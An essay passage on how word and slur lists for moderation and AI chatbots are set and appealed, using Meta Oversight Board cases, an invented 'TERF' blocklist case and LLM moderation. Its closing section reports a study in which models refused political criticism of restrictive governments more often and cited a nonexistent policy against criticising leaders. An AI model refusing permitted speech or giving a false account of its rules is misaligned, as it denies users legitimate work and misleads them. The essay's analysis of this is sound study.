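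Meta still labeled all seven recommendations as accepted at least in part, so counts of accepted recommendations need some caution. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, report that Meta has adopted about 75 percent of the Board's recommendations wholly or partly. Both are Board members, and the figure is the Board's own.

CyberWell, which monitors antisemitism online, disliked the opinion. Its *Shaheed* (2024) warned that the change could lead to more violent and pro-terror content, while Access Now's *A step in the right direction* welcomed the change. CyberWell also urged Meta to spend more on enforcing its remaining rules against glorifying violence. It could still read the Board's reasons and hold Meta to those rules. This is roughly how people behave when they can accept a decision they opposed, though one group's response is weak evidence.

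### The Board's cases on slur lists

Meta keeps separate slur lists for different regions, and the Oversight Board has gradually made them more open. In *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022), a case about an Instagram post that tried to reclaim Arabic insults for effeminate men, the Board asked Meta to explain how it creates, enforces and audits the lists.

Meta's *How We Create and Use Market-Specific Slur Lists* explains that reviewers lean towards treating a listed word as a violation when the context is unclear. This rule leaves the speaker to make the context clear, and outsiders could hardly criticise it before Meta published it. However, Meta refused to translate its reviewers' detailed guidance into Arabic, because all the reviewers read English and translations might lag behind changes.

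Publishing a process did not keep bad entries off Meta's lists. Before Turkey's 2023 elections, Meta removed political posts from three media organisations for containing "İngiliz uşağı", roughly "servant of the English". The posts already had more than 1.1 million views. Meta told the organisations that they had broken its hate speech policy, but not which rule. It also stopped one of them from posting for 24 hours. After the Oversight Board took up the cases, Meta decided the phrase should never have been on the list.

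An appeal can fail when it cannot change the word's place on the list, as a Kenyan case shows. The Oversight Board's *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur* concerns "tugeges", a word that became popular during Kenya's 2022 elections. Meta listed it as a slur in January 2024, defining it as an insult to the intelligence of Kikuyu people, Kenya's largest ethnic group. Many Kenyans also used it for anyone who followed a politician blindly.

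In early 2025 a Facebook user dismissed a politician's statement as meant for "tugeges". Meta's software removed the comment and put a strike on the user's account. The user appealed, and a moderator upheld the removal, which was correct under Meta's guidance because the word was on the list. The user then went to the Board, which consulted experts and asked Meta why it had listed the word. Meta took the word off the list in July and restored the comment, five months after the user posted it.

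In September 2023, four months before Meta listed the word, Kenya's national cohesion commission said it had no plans to ban it as hate speech. The commission later called the word hurtful, so Meta had some basis for its concern. Meta had promised annual audits, but the word stayed on the list for about 18 months. The company told the Board that how often it ran audits depended on its resources. With an expiry date, someone would have had to review the entry sooner.

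Even a justified entry on a sensitivity list can cause wrongful removals. Meta admits in *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) that it wrongly removed five posts with reclaimed or self-referential slurs, including a Greek drag queen's podcast clip and a video about a Dalit revolutionary in India. Meta's rules already allowed such uses, and the company restored the posts after the Oversight Board raised them.

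In the Turkish and Kenyan cases and with these five posts, Meta reversed its decisions after the Board asked about them, before any formal ruling. An outside body can therefore get mistakes corrected just by asking a company to justify its decisions. But the Board has issued only a little over 200 decisions since its launch, so nearly everyone depends on Meta's internal appeals. The Board's opinion on "shaheed" probably affected far more posts than all its rulings on individual posts together. An appeal body for an AI list should spend most of its time on disputed entries and leave individual mistakes to a faster procedure.

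### The Board's position in 2026

Carozza, in *META REAFFIRMS COMMITMENT TO OVERSIGHT BOARD WITH ADDITIONAL FUNDING*, announces that Meta will fund the Oversight Board through 2028 by paying into a trust that it cannot withdraw money from. Tolomia (2026), in *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running*, notes that nobody has disclosed the amount. The trust protects the Board from punishment for any one decision, but Meta can still decline to renew the funding.

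The Board also depends on Meta for information. In its five-year review, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Board acknowledges that it "never gets as much access or influence as it would like". No other social media platform has set up anything similar. According to a report cited in giga.law's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI*, Meta had so far declined to move ahead with letting the Board work for other companies.

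The Oversight Board is still taking cases that involve contested words. On December 2, it announced in *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) that it would review Meta's decision to disable an Instagram account with a racial slur in its name and Romanian fascist leaders in its profile picture.

Board members have also recommended their model to AI companies. Nossel, in *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, credits Anthropic with publishing its principles but objects that they give users no right to an explanation, an appeal or an independent review. Yoshino and Lemos add that an oversight body needs irrevocable funding, members with fixed terms and a duty to publish its reasons. Board members have an interest in their model's success, but the Kenyan case supports their main point. Meta's published definition of a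 slur was reasonable, but only an outsider noticed that the word didn't fit it.

### An invented case from proposal to appeal

In a hypothetical case, someone with gender-critical views proposes that a company make its chatbot block every prompt and answer containing "TERF". The proposal includes 50 posts in which people use the word to insult or threaten somebody.

The company's head of content policy, the named decider, publishes the proposal and allows 30 days for comments. Meanwhile, staff draw a random sample of texts that contain the word, and raters, including trans people and gender-critical feminists, label them as hostile or harmless. The company sets aside the texts on which the raters are split, which leaves 100 hostile and 300 harmless texts. Half of the harmless texts criticize the gender-critical movement and half are sympathetic to it.

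Two thousand people comment, but they make only five distinct arguments. A trans rights group objects that the entry would shield a political movement from criticism. A women's group replies that the word often accompanies threats, and a teacher points out that students couldn't ask what it means. A legislator's office writes to support the block. The company records the letter in its public log and answers its argument as it would anyone else's.

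It then compares the proposed blocklist with a classifier that looks for hostile uses:

| Filter | Hostile texts caught (of 100) | Harmless critical texts flagged (of 150) | Harmless sympathetic texts flagged (of 150) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | 100 | 150 | 150 |
| Classifier | 80 | 9 | 21 |
| Classifier after the appeal | 78 | 6 | 7 |

The decider rejects the blocklist because it would block three harmless texts for every hostile one. Under a narrower entry, the chatbot will not call anybody a "TERF" in its own voice or help a user insult somebody with the word, but it will explain, quote and discuss it. The classifier enforces the entry, and the training data stays as it is. The company publishes a reply that answers all five arguments and schedules a review in one year.

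The proposer appeals to an outside panel, arguing that the company should have blocked the word completely and that the classifier flags harmless texts from the proposer's side more than twice as often as those from the other side. The panel rejects the first argument but upholds the second, after finding that many of the flagged texts are by women quoting abuse they have received. The company gives the classifier clearer instructions about quotation, which almost closes the gap but lets two more hostile texts through.

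The proposer still doesn't have a complete block, and the list still includes an entry that the trans rights group opposed. Both parties know the reasons and what evidence to collect before the review. The procedure reached this result without having to settle whether the word is a slur.

### Secrecy, speed and the number of languages

A public list can help people avoid the words on it. David Tessler of Meta gave Canadian MPs this reason for not publishing the company's full list of dangerous organisations, and added that Meta had to protect its employees (testimony on openparliament.ca).

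The concern is serious for code words that people use to trade in abuse images or weapons, and a developer could show those entries only to an independent auditor. The concern is much weaker for contested terms. Nobody needs to disguise "Kashmir dispute", and a person who learns that a keyboard won't suggest it gains no dangerous ability. The concern also doesn't explain why Meta withheld even the total number of entries.

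Secrecy also gives limited protection, because people can discover what gets through by trying it. A filter that depends on keeping its word list secret will probably not work for long. In *Stop "Algospeak" Including Emojis Used for Hate Speech*, the Oversight Board overturned Meta's decisions to leave up two pieces of content that used emojis to compare Black people to monkeys.

Slang can also change faster than a committee can meet. The Library of Congress often takes more than ten weeks to change a heading, which would be too slow for a new insult during an election. A developer could add an urgent entry immediately and let it expire after 90 days unless it passes the full procedure. Speed matters just as much when a word has to come off the list. Meta listed "tugeges" more than a year after the election that made it popular, when its meaning was already changing.

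The number of languages is a harder problem, because no developer can hold a proper consultation in hundreds of them. Meta, with far more staff than most, has struggled with several. If a developer has nobody who can judge the evidence in a language, it should avoid blocking single words in that language and rely on narrower rules, such as those against threats. Speakers of that language would then have less protection from insults, but a foreigner's mistake would be less likely to block their ordinary speech. They should decide which they prefer, and publishing error rates by language would at least help them do so.

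### Private choice, capture and models without lists

A private company may generally choose its own words, as a newspaper does in its style guide, and few people think the newspaper owes them an appeal. But that right doesn't give anyone else a reason to accept the company's choice. The usual reply is that unhappy customers can leave, which assumes that they know about the filter and have an alternative.

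The wider a company's reach, the stronger the case for a full procedure also becomes. A small business that writes a list for its own chatbot could reasonably publish it and accept complaints. A company whose model runs inside thousands of other products makes choices for people who never dealt with it, much as the Library of Congress does for readers abroad.

Organised groups can capture a consultation. Researchers have found that industry dominates several important areas of US rulemaking and that many consultations attract no public-interest groups. The campaign against "Gender-critical feminism" reached mostly librarians. Consultation can also fail for lack of interest, as in the Kenyan case, which drew four public comments. Deciders can reduce the risk by weighing evidence instead of counting comments, asking who organised the comments, and paying for research on groups that have not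 responded. They cannot remove it, because whoever decides what counts as evidence has some of the same power over the outcome. But private lobbying is easier to hide when there is no consultation.

The procedure would still apply even if language models, which can judge a whole post in context, replaced word lists. Such a model still needs a policy, and a developer can put a sentence of that policy through the same procedure as a word. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) reports that Meta and other companies are moving towards these models for moderation. The Board expects them to explain decisions better and wrongly remove fewer posts, but warns of bias and of trouble with sarcasm and coded language.

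The procedure is harder to apply when nobody wrote the rule. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* tested ten models by asking them to write flyers and poems that criticised governments and leaders. On average, the models refused 34 percent of requests about places that restrict speech and 14 percent of those about places that do not. The requests went from an Australian address to servers mainly in the United States, so the restrictive laws did not apply to the user.

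Some models cited a general policy against criticising named leaders, then wrote flyers against President Trump or King Charles. The researchers found no sign that such a policy existed. They could not tell what caused the difference, though training data, safety training or deliberate restrictions could each have contributed. They used only a few prompts and warned that models change often, so the rates may not describe today's systems.

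In such a case, users have no entry to read or appeal, and the model's own explanation may be false. The developer can still measure how often the model refuses requests on different subjects and publish the rates. If it finds a gap like the one between 34 and 14 percent, it can treat the gap as a proposed entry on the list. It can then either give a reason that critics of those governments could accept or retrain the model to close the gap.
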